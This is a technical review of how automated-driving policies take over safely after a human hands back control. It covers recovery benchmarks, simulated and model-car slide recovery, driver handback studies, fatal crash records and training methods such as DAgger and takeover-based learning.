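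A plan can also end in a good position but not suit the car's current motion. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that is turning left when its planner chooses a correction to the right. Their program simulates how the car would follow each candidate plan from its present speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and favours plans that continue smoothly from the previous plan and the car's recent motion. When they added a check to DrivoR for consistency with the previous plan, its overall score rose from 54.56 to 56.70 without retraining. Some of this gain is probably automatic, because consistency between successive plans counts towards the benchmark score. Just after a handback, there is no previous plan to compare with unless the software was planning in the background while the human drove.

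### Repeated disturbances

A displaced start tests recovery from one disturbance. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead disturbed the car repeatedly, adding random errors to its steering and acceleration commands in nuPlan. Some errors changed at every step, and others persisted for about half a second, as a gust of crosswind might. Under the persistent errors, the planners trained by imitation kept drifting. CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning, lost at most 8% of its score even with the largest errors. It was the only reinforcement-learning planner in the comparison, so its training method may not fully explain the difference.

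*DriveMLP* (2026) shows the same contrast in selected examples. Random errors brought Diffusion Planner, an imitation policy, close to a neighbouring road user, and it did not correct its course. DriveMLP, which was trained by closed-loop reinforcement learning, stayed near the expert's path.

Adding the car's own motion to DriveMLP's inputs raised its score on val14 from 79 to 90. When the same network learned by imitation instead, this information lowered its score slightly, from 54.9 to 53.6. Withholding it from an imitation policy to discourage copying could therefore cause problems after a handback, because the policy might have no input showing that the car is still turning.

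### A proposed test of recovery by distance and angle

The recovery test proposed in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* would be closer to a handback test, because the policy would keep driving after the start. The tester would place the car 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane's centre, pointing along the lane or turned 15 or 30 degrees to either side. The car would recover if, within five seconds and without a collision, it came within 0.5 m of the centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and then stayed there for one second. The success rate for each combination of offset and angle would show which starting states the policy has trouble recovering from.

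Nobody has yet reported results from this test. During ordinary runs with no other traffic, the study's author saw the policy leave the lane or the road, steer back and carry on, but did not count these recoveries or the failures. The observation is still interesting because the training drives began at most 0.25 m and 3 degrees off and included no demonstrations of recovery from large errors. However, the policy received the exact position of the lane's centre from the simulator's map, which a real car would have to estimate.

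The protocol specifies the car's position and angle but not its speed, which matters just as much. Suppose a car points away from the lane by an angle ψ. At speed v and sideways acceleration a, it turns on a circle of radius v²/a. Before it is parallel to the lane again, it moves a further

(v²/a)(1 − cos ψ)

to the side. The table uses a firm sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and assumes that the car neither slows down nor needs time to begin turning. The lower speed is about that of the study's training drives.

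| Angle away from the lane | Further sideways movement at 8 m/s | At 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | less than 1 cm | 2 cm |
| 5° | 6 cm | 0.6 m |
| 15° | 0.5 m | 5.3 m |
| 30° | 2.1 m | 21 m |

Starting with the car pointed 30 degrees away from the lane direction is difficult on a town street. At motorway speed, it would take the car off most roads whoever was driving, so a failure would provide no information about the policy.

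The roadworks driver's car, angled one degree toward the lane line and 0.8 seconds from touching it, is much easier to recover. A gentle sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² would straighten it within 10 cm of sideways travel, so the system has nearly 0.6 seconds to start turning and still avoid the line. If a policy fails from this start, the likely cause is a late or wrong command, because the car can easily make the correction.

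### Starting in a slide

The calculation above assumes that the tyres grip. A tyre produces sideways force by pointing slightly away from its direction of travel. The force grows with that angle up to a peak, then falls as the tyre begins to slide. Past the peak, turning the front wheels further can reduce their sideways force.

A car's slide can be described by its sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it is moving, and its yaw rate, how fast it rotates about a vertical axis. Electronic stability control, which is common in production cars, brakes individual wheels to stop a slide from developing. Ilie and colleagues instead set out to recover a car that is already sliding.

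They count the car as recovered at the first moment when all of these conditions hold:

- The front wheels are within about 10 degrees of straight.
- Sideslip is at most about 4 degrees, and yaw rate at most about 10 degrees a second.
- The car points within about 5 degrees of its path and is no more than 1.1 m from it.
- Sideslip and yaw rate are not changing too quickly.

The run fails if the car is ever more than 1.1 m from the path. The limit on how fast sideslip can change is meant to rule out cars that are only passing through a steady state, but it is a loose limit. It allows up to 400 degrees a second, so a car could conceivably pass while swinging from one slide into another. The CARLA protocol avoids this by requiring the car to hold its position for one second.

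Each simulated test started the vehicle in the middle of a straight lane with one of 294 combinations of sideslip, yaw rate, speed and heading. Sideslip ranged up to 80 degrees either way and yaw rate up to 745 degrees a second, at speeds of 4 and 5 m/s. Ilie and colleagues widened these ranges until no controller could recover from the most extreme combinations. Some starts are therefore probably uncontrollable, and even a perfect driver might fail many of the 294 tests.

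| Controller | Recoveries from 294 starts |
|---|---|
| Path tracker | 38 |
| Predictive control | 43 |
| Policy trained on recovery from wider starting ranges | 87 |
| Policy trained on recovery, with ranges widened in stages | 92 |
| Policy trained only on recovery | 94 |
| Policy trained only on racing | 95 |
| Policy trained on racing, then on recovery | 109 |

The path tracker steers according to the car's distance and angle from the path, and is designed to hold the starting speed. Predictive control repeatedly calculates a short sequence of commands from a model of the car, but here it used a simplified tyre model to make the calculation fast enough.

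The racing policy did as well as the policy trained only on recovery, although it had no recovery training itself. It had learned to drift through corners because this was the fastest way round the track, so its training included a lot of controlling slides. This helped most when the car was rotating further into its slide. The policy trained on both tasks recovered from 37 of the 38 starts that the path tracker could recover from, and from 72 of the other 256. Those 72 starts are controllable states outside the path tracker's feasible set.

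All the learned policies faced many conditions that were new to them. Standard recovery training covered sideslips of up to 20 degrees and yaw rates of up to 45 degrees a second, and only six of the 294 starts fall within both limits. Training from wider ranges did not help, although practising from varied states greatly reduced the walking robots' falls in the relay experiments. The choice of states may explain this. Self-Trajectory Augmentation mostly stored states from which the robot had gone on to do well, whereas a randomly chosen slide may be beyond recovery and teach the policy little. The difference between 87 and 94 is also small enough to be due to chance.

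### From simulated slides to a real model car

Ilie and colleagues then tested the path tracker and the best policy on a real 1:10-scale car, with slippery tyre covers on a smooth floor. They drove the car into a slide by remote control and recorded the commands. In each run, the software replayed those commands and then gave one of the controllers full control mid-slide. This is close to a handback because a human's commands produced the starting state, but no human was driving during the tests, and the researchers chose when to transfer control.

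| Typical state at the transfer | Path tracker | Policy trained on racing, then recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: sideslip 6°, yaw rate 45°/s | 21 of 30 (70%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Medium: sideslip 19°, yaw rate 92°/s | 4 of 30 (13%) | 28 of 29 (97%) |
| Hard: sideslip 28°, yaw rate 120°/s, pointing 36° off the path | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The same commands produced a slightly different slide each time, so the results cover a small range of states around each typical one. With only 30 runs, the policy's true success rate in the hard state could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The path tracker is also a weak baseline, because it cannot brake to recover.

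The policy had advantages in this test that it would not have on the road. Motion-capture cameras in the room measured the car's position and movement 200 times a second, whereas a road car has to estimate its sideslip from its own sensors. The path was straight and there was no other traffic. The lane was 2.2 m wide, equivalent to 22 m for a full-sized car, or about six motorway lanes, so a recovery that counted as a success here could take a real car across several lanes of traffic.

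After each recovery, the model car stopped. The experiment shows that a specialist controller can steady a sliding car, but not that an ordinary driving policy could resume from the state in which the controller leaves the car.

### Starting in conflict with traffic

A policy that is good at getting back into its lane may still be bad at avoiding other vehicles. In another *ChauffeurNet* test, the car had to steer round a parked car, again from 20 starts. One of the two versions that had recovered from every displaced start hit the parked car about half the time. The other, whose training ignored the human's path in a random half of the examples, hit it in 10% of runs. Some of those starts were so fast that the car may not have had time to steer round it.

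The ranking of the two versions reversed when the car came up behind a slow vehicle instead. The version that was better at passing the parked car tried to overtake too aggressively in two runs and clipped the left edge of the road. A single recovery score would have hidden these differences.

The navhard results are weaker evidence about handling traffic than they appear. DrivoR still avoided most collisions from the displaced starts, where its collision score fell from 99.1 to 92.3. Löwens and colleagues also ran their version without live camera images on this benchmark, and it scored close to the original. Its collision score did not drop much even though it could not detect the vehicles around it, and the main drawback was slower progress. Evidently, a policy can do well from most of these starts by driving cautiously along a familiar road.

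The other vehicles in navhard also keep to the centre of their lanes and, as in nuPlan, adjust their speed by a formula. A human driver who sees a car drifting across the line might instead swerve or sound the horn.

### Separating the car's state from the scene

To find out whether a failure comes from the car's state or from the traffic, a tester has to vary one while keeping the other the same. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) does something similar in CARLA. In each scene, a programmed expert drives to a point just before it would have to react to a hazard. The dataset then includes the expert's own continuation and 12 alternatives, in which the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right, each at three strengths. The alternative action lasts 2.5 seconds, and then the expert takes control again. The final dataset has 606 scenes and 7,878 continuations.

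Khanzada and colleagues built the dataset to train models that predict the results of an action, so they varied the action and not the starting state. However, after those 2.5 seconds the car has reached up to 12 different states in nearly the same scene. A tester could hand control to the policy under test at that point, instead of to the expert. The tester would know that a starting state is controllable if the expert had driven successfully from it.

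Such a test could also run every start with and without a nearby vehicle. Suppose it gave these failure rates, which are invented for illustration:

| State of the car | Empty road | Lorry alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Centred and steady | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Displaced | 1% | 12% |
| Sliding | 30% | 60% |

Displacement alone adds 0.9 percentage points to the failure rate, and the lorry alone adds 0.4. If the two effects added up, a displaced car beside a lorry would fail 1.4% of the time. The actual rate is 10.6 points higher because the policy has to correct the car's position and avoid the lorry at once. This effect would not appear in tests on an empty road or in tests in traffic that always began with a steady car.

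The main practical difficulty is making the scenes match. BranchDrive replays each route from the beginning with the same settings, but other road users may not end up in exactly the same places. In the held-out test data, 94.6% of the alternative runs matched the original closely enough before the branch. Khanzada and colleagues had aimed for 98%, and they kept only the scenes in which all the alternatives matched.

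Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting their robots from exact copies of a state. For a car in traffic, an exact copy would also have to include the traffic lights, the software controlling every other vehicle, and the random numbers that software will use next.

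## What do studies of drivers and records from real roads show?

Researchers chose the starting states in all these tests. On real roads, the starting state depends on when drivers hand back control and how they were driving just before.

### How long drivers take to hand over control

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) timed transfers of control in both directions. Its 26 participants drove a simulated three-lane motorway at 70 mph in moderate traffic and remained responsible for safety throughout. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a computer-generated voice either asked them to resume control or told them automation was available. They switched by pressing a button on a tablet beside them, and the researchers had told them to switch only when they felt safe. While the system drove, they watched the road in one drive and read a magazine in another.

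The table gives the median time to switch, with the shortest and longest times in brackets. The figures come from Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017).

| Transfer | Drive without reading | Drive with reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human to system (handback) | 4.2 s (2.8–23.9) | 4.4 s (2.9–23.2) |
| System to human (takeover) | 4.6 s (2.0–25.8) | 6.1 s (3.2–21.0) |

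Reading a magazine slowed takeovers by about 1.5 seconds but made no significant difference to handback times, presumably because drivers had already put the magazine down. Eriksson found no earlier paper that had timed handbacks.

The range matters more than the median because at 70 mph a car covers about 130 m in 4.2 seconds and almost 750 m in 23.9 seconds, so the traffic may have changed completely between the system's offer and the driver's response. A long delay isn't necessarily a bad sign. Eriksson suggests that drivers may wait until they think the system can cope, which could mean letting a lorry pass first. But the experiment recorded only reaction times and workload, so it can't show whether the slower drivers left the car in a better state.

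*Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions between Adaptive Cruise Control and Manual Driving* (Varotto, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2014), an earlier simulator study, tested adaptive cruise control, a supervised system that holds a set speed and keeps a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. For one group of drivers, the system failed on a motorway, and about 500 m later a message announced that it was working again. Drivers took a median of 5.8 seconds to switch it back on, and two never did. In that time, the median change in speed was a drop of 4.2 km/h, although some drivers sped up. A drop this small is harmless on an open road, but it shows that the car's state can change while the driver is responding to the message.

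### When drivers are wrong about who is driving

Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. When a driver tries to hand back control, the most dangerous mistake is believing that the system is driving when it has refused control or accepted only part of the task.

Drivers can easily hand over only part of the task, because many cars control speed and steering separately. Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022), in *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, recorded people driving BMWs and Teslas in the Netherlands and distinguished six combinations of system states. Cruise control could be off, on, or overridden by the accelerator, and in each case lane keeping could be on or off. In the BMWs, either system could run without the other, so a driver who switched on cruise control and let go of the wheel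 might have left the car with nothing steering it.

Data from Super Cruise, GM's supervised hands-free system, may bear on this. In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected data over the air from 2,642 Cadillacs for 14 months. They examined 137,548 occasions when the system told the driver to take the wheel. In about 4% of these (some 5,500), the driver switched the system off, for instance by braking, but did not start to steer.

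Some of these drivers may have believed the car would keep steering while they braked. Others may have been slow to reach the wheel, and the data include no video that could show which explanation is right. With a warning, drivers began steering after about 1.75 seconds on average. That figure is rough because the cars reported changes only once a second and every warning lasted at least one second.

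Without a clear warning, the confusion could last much longer. Eriksson describes a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which the automation switched off without notice and drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. At 25 m/s, a car travels 250 to 375 m in that time. A driver who has just pressed the button might notice sooner, because they were steering a moment ago, while the drivers in the study had been letting the system drive. But a silent failure is especially awkward during a handback because the driver has just decided to stop steering.

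A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 may involve mode confusion. According to FOX 26's *Tesla official says driver in deadly Katy crash overrode self-driving*, the driver told authorities that the Tesla was on autopilot when it left a residential street and hit a house, killing a woman inside. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car reached 73 mph, and the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact.

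Both statements could be true if the driver had switched the system on and did not realise that the accelerator overrode it. The driver might also have pressed the wrong pedal or given a false account. When the story appeared, the federal investigation had not yet established what happened, so the case is only a possible example.

### How often drivers switch assistance back on

LeBlanc and colleagues counted 304,376 Super Cruise engagements in 25,489 hours of assisted driving, or about 12 an hour. Half lasted less than 2.6 minutes. When a driver switched the system on more than once in a trip, the median time between engagements was 49 seconds. Many handbacks therefore happen within a minute of the driver taking control.

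The count leaves out many shorter interventions. In 57% of engagements, the driver steered at least once while Super Cruise stayed on, for example to change lanes. These interventions usually lasted nine seconds or less. Including the handbacks that followed them could bring the total closer to half a million.

In an MIT study of people driving with Super Cruise, drivers took control and gave it back far more often than the study's leader, Pnina Gershon, had expected. Gershon had thought they would switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the motorway, American Press reported in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021).

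Most of these handbacks probably happened in easy conditions. In the GM data, 73% of assisted driving came from engagements in which traffic flowed freely throughout. Typical speeds in such traffic were close to the limit and about the same as when people drove themselves. Drivers used the system less in rain, in cities and on curves. Super Cruise's engagement checks also prevent it from engaging in many of the states that are hardest to continue from.

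The data cannot show how difficult the remaining states were, because the cars reported their location and when Super Cruise switched on or off, but not their distance to other vehicles. A car alone on the road would look the same in the records as one alongside a lorry.

### What the car does in the next few seconds

Like Mazda's lane keeping, adaptive cruise control can resume without the driver pressing a button. In the cars Varotto and colleagues studied in the Netherlands, a driver could override the system by pressing the accelerator. When the driver released the pedal, the system resumed with its earlier settings.

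Drivers often use this override to overtake, as Pauwelussen and Feenstra found in *Driver behavior analysis during ACC activation and deactivation* (2010), an analysis of a road trial. They measured the time gap, which is how long the car would take to reach the back of the vehicle ahead if that vehicle stood still. According to Varotto and colleagues' summary, the gap fell below one second in 57% of cases just before an override and in 72% just after it began. When the driver releases the pedal, the system may therefore have to start much closer to another vehicle than it would normally follow. In other cases, the driver has already pulled out and the lane ahead is clear.

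The gap to the vehicle ahead was larger once the system had resumed than when the driver was overriding it or had switched it off. But widening the gap takes time. If the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 24 m apart, the time gap is 0.8 seconds. A system with a target of 1.5 seconds needs 45 m, so the car has to drop back by 21 m. It could slow at a gentle 1 m/s² for 4.6 seconds and then regain its speed at the same rate, which would take just over nine seconds in total.

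At the start of those nine seconds, the system has little time to react if the vehicle ahead brakes. If both vehicles brake equally hard from the same speed, the system must start braking within the time gap, here 0.8 seconds, to avoid a collision. It could widen the gap sooner by braking harder, but that could surprise the driver behind.

The driver may also dislike the manoeuvre, since halfway through it the car is about 16 km/h slower than the vehicle ahead and the driver may see no reason for this. In *Resuming Manual Control or Not?*, Varotto, Farah and colleagues studied 23 drivers on a motorway near Munich and found that drivers were more likely to override cruise control with the accelerator in the first few seconds after switching it on. Possible reasons are that the drivers disagreed with the system's gap or that the set speed was too low. In either case, control may pass between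 the driver and the system several times before the car settles.

The Dutch study by Varotto and colleagues also suggests that short gaps become less common as the system keeps driving. They divided motorway driving by ten people into ten-second intervals. Of 3,731 intervals with a gap longer than one second, 370 (9.9%) were followed by an interval with a gap shorter than one second. After allowing for speed, traffic and other factors, they found that this change was less likely when cruise control and lane keeping were on, and even less likely the longer they had been on. However, speeding became more likely with time.

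These data probably leave out the worst handbacks. The analysis includes only stretches where the lane, the settings and the state of the system stayed the same for more than 20 seconds, so it excludes any handback where the driver switched the system on, disliked what it did and took over five seconds later. Serious events were also too rare to analyse. Braking harder than 4 m/s² occurred in only 12 of the 7,175 intervals.

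GM's larger fleet recorded more hard braking, and on the same roads at similar times of day, braking harder than 2.6 m/s² was 1.7 times as likely when people drove themselves or used only cruise control as when they used Super Cruise. But LeBlanc and colleagues compared whole stretches of driving. The average engagement lasted about five minutes, so its first five seconds made up less than 2% of the assisted time. Even if hard braking had been ten times as frequent in those seconds, the overall rate would have risen by only about 15%.

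The researchers did look separately at the five seconds after Super Cruise switched off. Each time this happened, they found other trips in which the same car had passed the same place without Super Cruise, marked the matching point as a "phantom" disengagement, and compared the braking that followed. When the system had asked the driver to take over for reasons other than inattention or an exit, hard braking was more common than in the comparison trips. The data did not show whether the driver or the car had braked.

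The same method would work for handbacks. Researchers could mark each moment a driver switched on Super Cruise, find matching points in manual trips and compare the next five seconds. The comparison would still mix good and bad starting states, but it would show whether the first few seconds are riskier than the rest of the engagement.

### A fatal crash ten seconds after engagement

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under the side of a lorry's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The Tesla was using Autopilot, a supervised system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering (Autosteer). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and two sets of video in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

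| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.3 s | The driver switched on cruise control at 69 mph, on a road with a 55 mph limit |
| 9.9 s | The driver switched on Autosteer, which completed the handback |
| 7.7 s | From here on, the car detected no steering force from the driver |
| About 4 s | Another car passed in front of the lorry, which then began to cross the road |
| 0 s | The Tesla hit the trailer without having braked or steered away |

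The evidence suggests that the hazard developed after the handback and did not come from the state the driver left. At the handback, the car was in its lane, which was clear ahead, about 300 m from the point of impact. At 69 mph, it needed about 60 m to stop with hard braking of 8 m/s². When the lorry began to cross, the car was about 120 m away, which left about two seconds to react before braking. The state was therefore controllable at the handback and for several seconds afterwards. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action.

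The crash would probably still have happened if Autopilot had already been driving for an hour. Tesla told the investigators that the car's vision system had not consistently tracked the lorry as an object or a threat, and that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic. The NTSB had also investigated a similar fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016.

The crash's timing, soon after the handback, is only weak evidence that the handback caused it. If Autopilot engagements averaged five minutes, as Super Cruise engagements do, the first ten seconds would make up about 3% of assisted driving, so roughly one crash in 30 would happen in those seconds by chance.

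The handback did matter through its effect on the car driver, who stopped applying detectable force to the wheel about two seconds after switching on Autosteer. At that speed, the first warning to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds. Autosteer therefore ran for most of its first ten seconds without the attentive supervision it needed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

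The driver also handed over control in the wrong place. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for roads without cross traffic, but this road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. The software still let the driver switch it on, which the NTSB listed among the factors that contributed to the crash. The car's position and angle were fine, and its speed, though above the limit, left room to stop. But the state a driver leaves includes the road, and in that sense this was a bad handback, because the system was unsuited to the cross traffic that is likely on this kind of road.

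### When someone else has moved a driverless vehicle

The British proposal to let road safety agents, such as police officers, drive a driverless vehicle also allows for remote intervention. Its examples of instructions, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include pulling over, getting out of the way, staying off a particular road and not overtaking.

The vehicle will often be stationary when the software regains control. This is a big advantage over a handback on a motorway, because the vehicle can wait while the software checks its position and builds a fresh record of the traffic. However, the vehicle may be in an unusual place, such as on a verge or at an angle across a junction, and policies trained by imitation sometimes fail to move off from rest.

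The officer's instruction may also still apply after the automated system resumes driving. If an officer drives a vehicle away from a closed road and the software then returns to its old route plan, the vehicle could turn round and head for the closure, even if the policy steers well from where the officer left it.

The UN working group lists remote assistance among the subjects the original rules did not cover. To judge how well fleets resume, researchers would need operators' logs of what each vehicle did in the first minute or so after regaining control. The logs would have to include uneventful cases, because researchers cannot tell from incidents alone how often resumption goes well.

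### Why crash and disengagement records cannot give a failure rate

Public records provide neither the number of handbacks nor the number of failures that began with a bad inherited state, so they can't be used to calculate how often handbacks fail. The best-known records of automated driving, the disengagement reports that California introduced for companies testing on its roads, count transfers from the system to a human. A bad handback could appear among them if a test driver had to take over again a few seconds later, but the count doesn't separate that case from a takeover after an hour of smooth driving.

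Crash reports don't necessarily show whether an assistance system was still on at impact, because US rules require manufacturers to report a fatal crash if a supervised system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before. One example is a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*, which summarizes a report by the news site Electrek, a Tesla Model Y crossed a grassy median, hit a tree and collided with an oncoming car, killing its driver.

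Tesla's entry in the federal database lists the system's status as "Verified Engaged", meaning the company's data confirmed it was on at some point in those 30 seconds. The police said the driver had lost control of the car. The entry does not establish whether the system or the driver was steering when the car left the road. Tesla withheld the software version, its description of the crash and whether the system was meant to operate on that road, saying this was confidential business information.

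At least four different histories would produce the same entry.

| The last 30 seconds | In control at impact | Recent handback? |
|---|---|---|
| The system drives throughout | System | No |
| The system drives, then the human takes over 10 s before impact | Human | No |
| The human drives, then hands over 10 s before impact | System | Yes |
| The human hands over 20 s before impact and takes over again 5 s before | Human | Yes |

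The Delray Beach crash had the history in the third row, which investigators could establish only because they had detailed data from the car. The public entry for Vineland fits any of the four histories.

The 30-second rule prevents a manufacturer from leaving out a crash because the system switched off a moment before impact. It also means that some of the reported crashes happen while a human is driving. If drivers used their systems as Super Cruise drivers do, up to about 9% of the time covered by the rule would be human driving just after the system had switched off. The share of reported crashes that happen during this human driving could be much higher, because people often take over when they see trouble coming.

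The rule also depends on the manufacturer learning about the crash. Tesla said it had learned of the Vineland crash from the media. It had data transmitted by the car but did not indicate that it had video or data from the car's crash recorder.

Better recorders would help only if they also kept data from handbacks that went well, but most recorders save data around a crash. In a paper on heavy vehicles listed by GlobalAutoRegs, trade groups for vehicle makers and parts suppliers argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that must be kept for several months, and that detecting a collision is more workable. A recorder triggered only by collisions would keep no data from a lorry that braked hard after a bad handback and narrowly missed the car ahead.

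GM's fleet data, which cover 304,376 Super Cruise engagements, come closest to a count of handbacks. No car in the fleet sent an automatic crash notification from a compatible road during the study, whether the system or the driver was in control. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Here that limit is about one serious crash per 100,000 engagements.

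That limit applies to the whole mix of handbacks that Super Cruise drivers made and the system accepted. Suppose that 1% of them, or about 3,000, left the car in an awkward state. With no crashes among those 3,000, the true rate from awkward states could still be as high as one in 1,000. To lower the limit for awkward states to one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 awkward handbacks without a serious crash. If 1% of handbacks are awkward, that would require 30 million handbacks, with the car's state recorded at each one to show which were awkward.

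## Can training widen the range of states from which a policy can resume?

Developers can try to make handbacks safer by enlarging the policy's feasible set in training, without waiting for millions of awkward handbacks on the road. Practice from varied states, as in Self-Trajectory Augmentation, worked well for the simulated robots, but widening the range of starting slides did not help the model racing car. Evidently, both the choice of states and what the policy learns to do in them matter. Ordinary driving recordings contain few awkward states, so each method has to produce some and then supply either a good action for each one or a way to score the actions the policy tries.

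### Recoveries made from ordinary recordings

The oldest methods alter recordings of normal driving. In view shifting, software changes a camera image to look as if the car were, for example, half a metre further left, or uses an image from a second camera mounted to one side. It then replaces the recorded steering with a value that would bring the car back. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s and should rejoin the human's path in two seconds, it has to aim for a point 50 m ahead and about 0.6 degrees to the right. This produces examples of recovery without anyone having to drive off course. But shifting a flat image distorts nearby objects, so the method suits only small displacements, and a simple steering formula doesn't include other traffic, such as a lorry in the next lane.

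Noise injection physically moves the car off its path. Software briefly disturbs the steering while an expert drives, and the recording captures the expert's correction. Codevilla and colleagues collected corrections this way in simulation, where a disturbance cannot hurt anyone. *ChauffeurNet* instead alters paths, applying the idea of view shifting to a policy that receives an overhead picture of the road.

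Both methods mainly add states near the expert's normal path to the feasible set. They probably cover the state of the roadworks driver's car, but not that of a car halfway through an overtake.

### Expert labels in the policy's own states

Disturbances that engineers choose may not resemble the mistakes a particular policy makes. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects those mistakes directly. Ross and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

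1. Train a first policy on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the policy drive and save the states it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may control the car part of the time.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each saved state.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy. At the end, keep whichever round's policy drives best.

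If the first policy drifts left, the second one trains on states to the left of the lane's centre, with the expert's corrections. DAgger thus aims for a low error rate in the policy's own states, as the linear error bound requires. But the policy's driving still determines which states the expert labels. If the policy never overtakes, the expert labels no states from the middle of an overtake, where a human may hand over control. A version for handbacks would start the policy in step 2 from states in which people had handed over.

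In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured how far the states a driving model reaches differ from those in its training data. They studied SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera and builds on a language model. They compared times to collision, which are predictions of how soon the car will hit another road user. SimLingo's training data contained few very short times because the program that supplied the examples drove well. Very short times were much more common when SimLingo drove the Bench2Drive routes itself. Collisions accounted for 53 of the 68 failures the researchers analysed.

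Zhong and colleagues also found that an expert's plans often fail in the moments before a collision, so a policy trained on them would learn to copy actions that don't work. The usual expert in this work is PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that receives the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. The team used it to generate a plan for each state that SimLingo passed through during the two seconds before a collision, then simulated the plans. About 30% still led to a predicted collision, and 43% did in the last second. PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking along its planned route, which fails if the car is already too close to stop.

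RoG-DAgger changes the expert in three ways:

- If braking alone would fail, the expert tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 cm, up to 3 m. In junctions it also tries keeping a quarter or half of the car's current speed. It accepts a plan only if the simulated car stays within the lane limits and hits nothing.
- In one of the two rounds of data collection, the expert takes control late, when braking would no longer prevent the collision but another plan still would. Zhong and colleagues call the last such moment the point of no return.
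- The expert ignores road users outside the camera's view, because the policy could not learn to react to them.

The point of no return estimates where the controllable states end, so training from just before it covers states well outside the original policy's feasible set. The estimate can be too early or too late, because the simulation assumes that other drivers will not react and the search may overlook a way out.

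| Test | Measure | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | routes completed without a violation | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Longest6 v2 (routes about ten times as long) | driving score out of 100 | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar situations | routes completed without a violation | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar situations | driving score out of 100 | 82.6 | 80.2 |

When the researchers left out the seconds before each failure and trained only on what the expert did after taking control, the Bench2Drive success rate reached just 68.0%. Most of the gain in success rate therefore came from learning to avoid trouble rather than from learning to recover from it, the skill closer to what a handback requires.

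PDM-Lite drove better than the new expert but was not better for training the policy. It completed 92% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation, compared with 82% for the new expert, yet a conventional version of DAgger with PDM-Lite as the expert left the policy's success rate almost unchanged at 66.7%.

### Takeovers as training data

When a human takes over from a policy, the recording shows both what the policy did and what the human did instead. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on such recordings in two stages, although in its simulations PDM-Lite took over instead of a human. PDM-Lite took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount.

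In the first stage, the policy learned to imitate the expert's actions from a mix of takeovers and the original recordings, as in DAgger. In the second stage, the algorithm compared the expert's action in each takeover state with the action the policy currently rated most probable, and adjusted the policy to favour the expert's. Liu and colleagues added the second stage because imitation makes good actions more probable but does too little to suppress bad ones. They then collected new takeovers with the improved policy and repeated both stages.

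After four rounds, the Bench2Drive driving score rose from 61.8 to 71.4 and the success rate from 25.4% to 40.8%. The paper gives both gains as 15.48%, but the first is a relative increase and the second is in percentage points. A fifth round brought no clear gain. In the first round, imitation alone raised the success rate to 29.8%, preferences alone to 33.2%, and the two together to 34.9%.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to the second before each takeover. The expert had not yet acted, so there was no steering or braking to copy. The paper's method, TakeVLA, trained SimLingo to produce a suitable warning in words, such as an instruction to stop now, and SimLingo's driving then depends on that warning. The policy was also trained by reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions that began in states around the takeover. It tried eight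 responses from each state, and the reward penalized collisions and distance from the expert's path.

After three rounds, SimLingo's driving score had risen from 84.8 to 89.7 and its success rate from 64.8% to 73.7%. Its average time to collision rose by 12%, from about 7.2 to 8.1 seconds, so it also kept larger safety margins.

Real takeovers are messier because drivers sometimes intervene late or for no good reason. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 real takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording ran from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Most takeovers involved navigation, lane changes or avoiding obstacles.

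If a driver swerved late around a street sweeper, copying the recording would teach the policy to swerve late too. Ren and colleagues therefore made copies of each correction, shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and added variations on the policy's own plans in case the driver had intervened unnecessarily. They trained a second network to score these candidates. A training example was replaced only if it fell within the six seconds before a takeover and a candidate scored clearly higher than what had happened, which was the case for about a third of the examples in that window.

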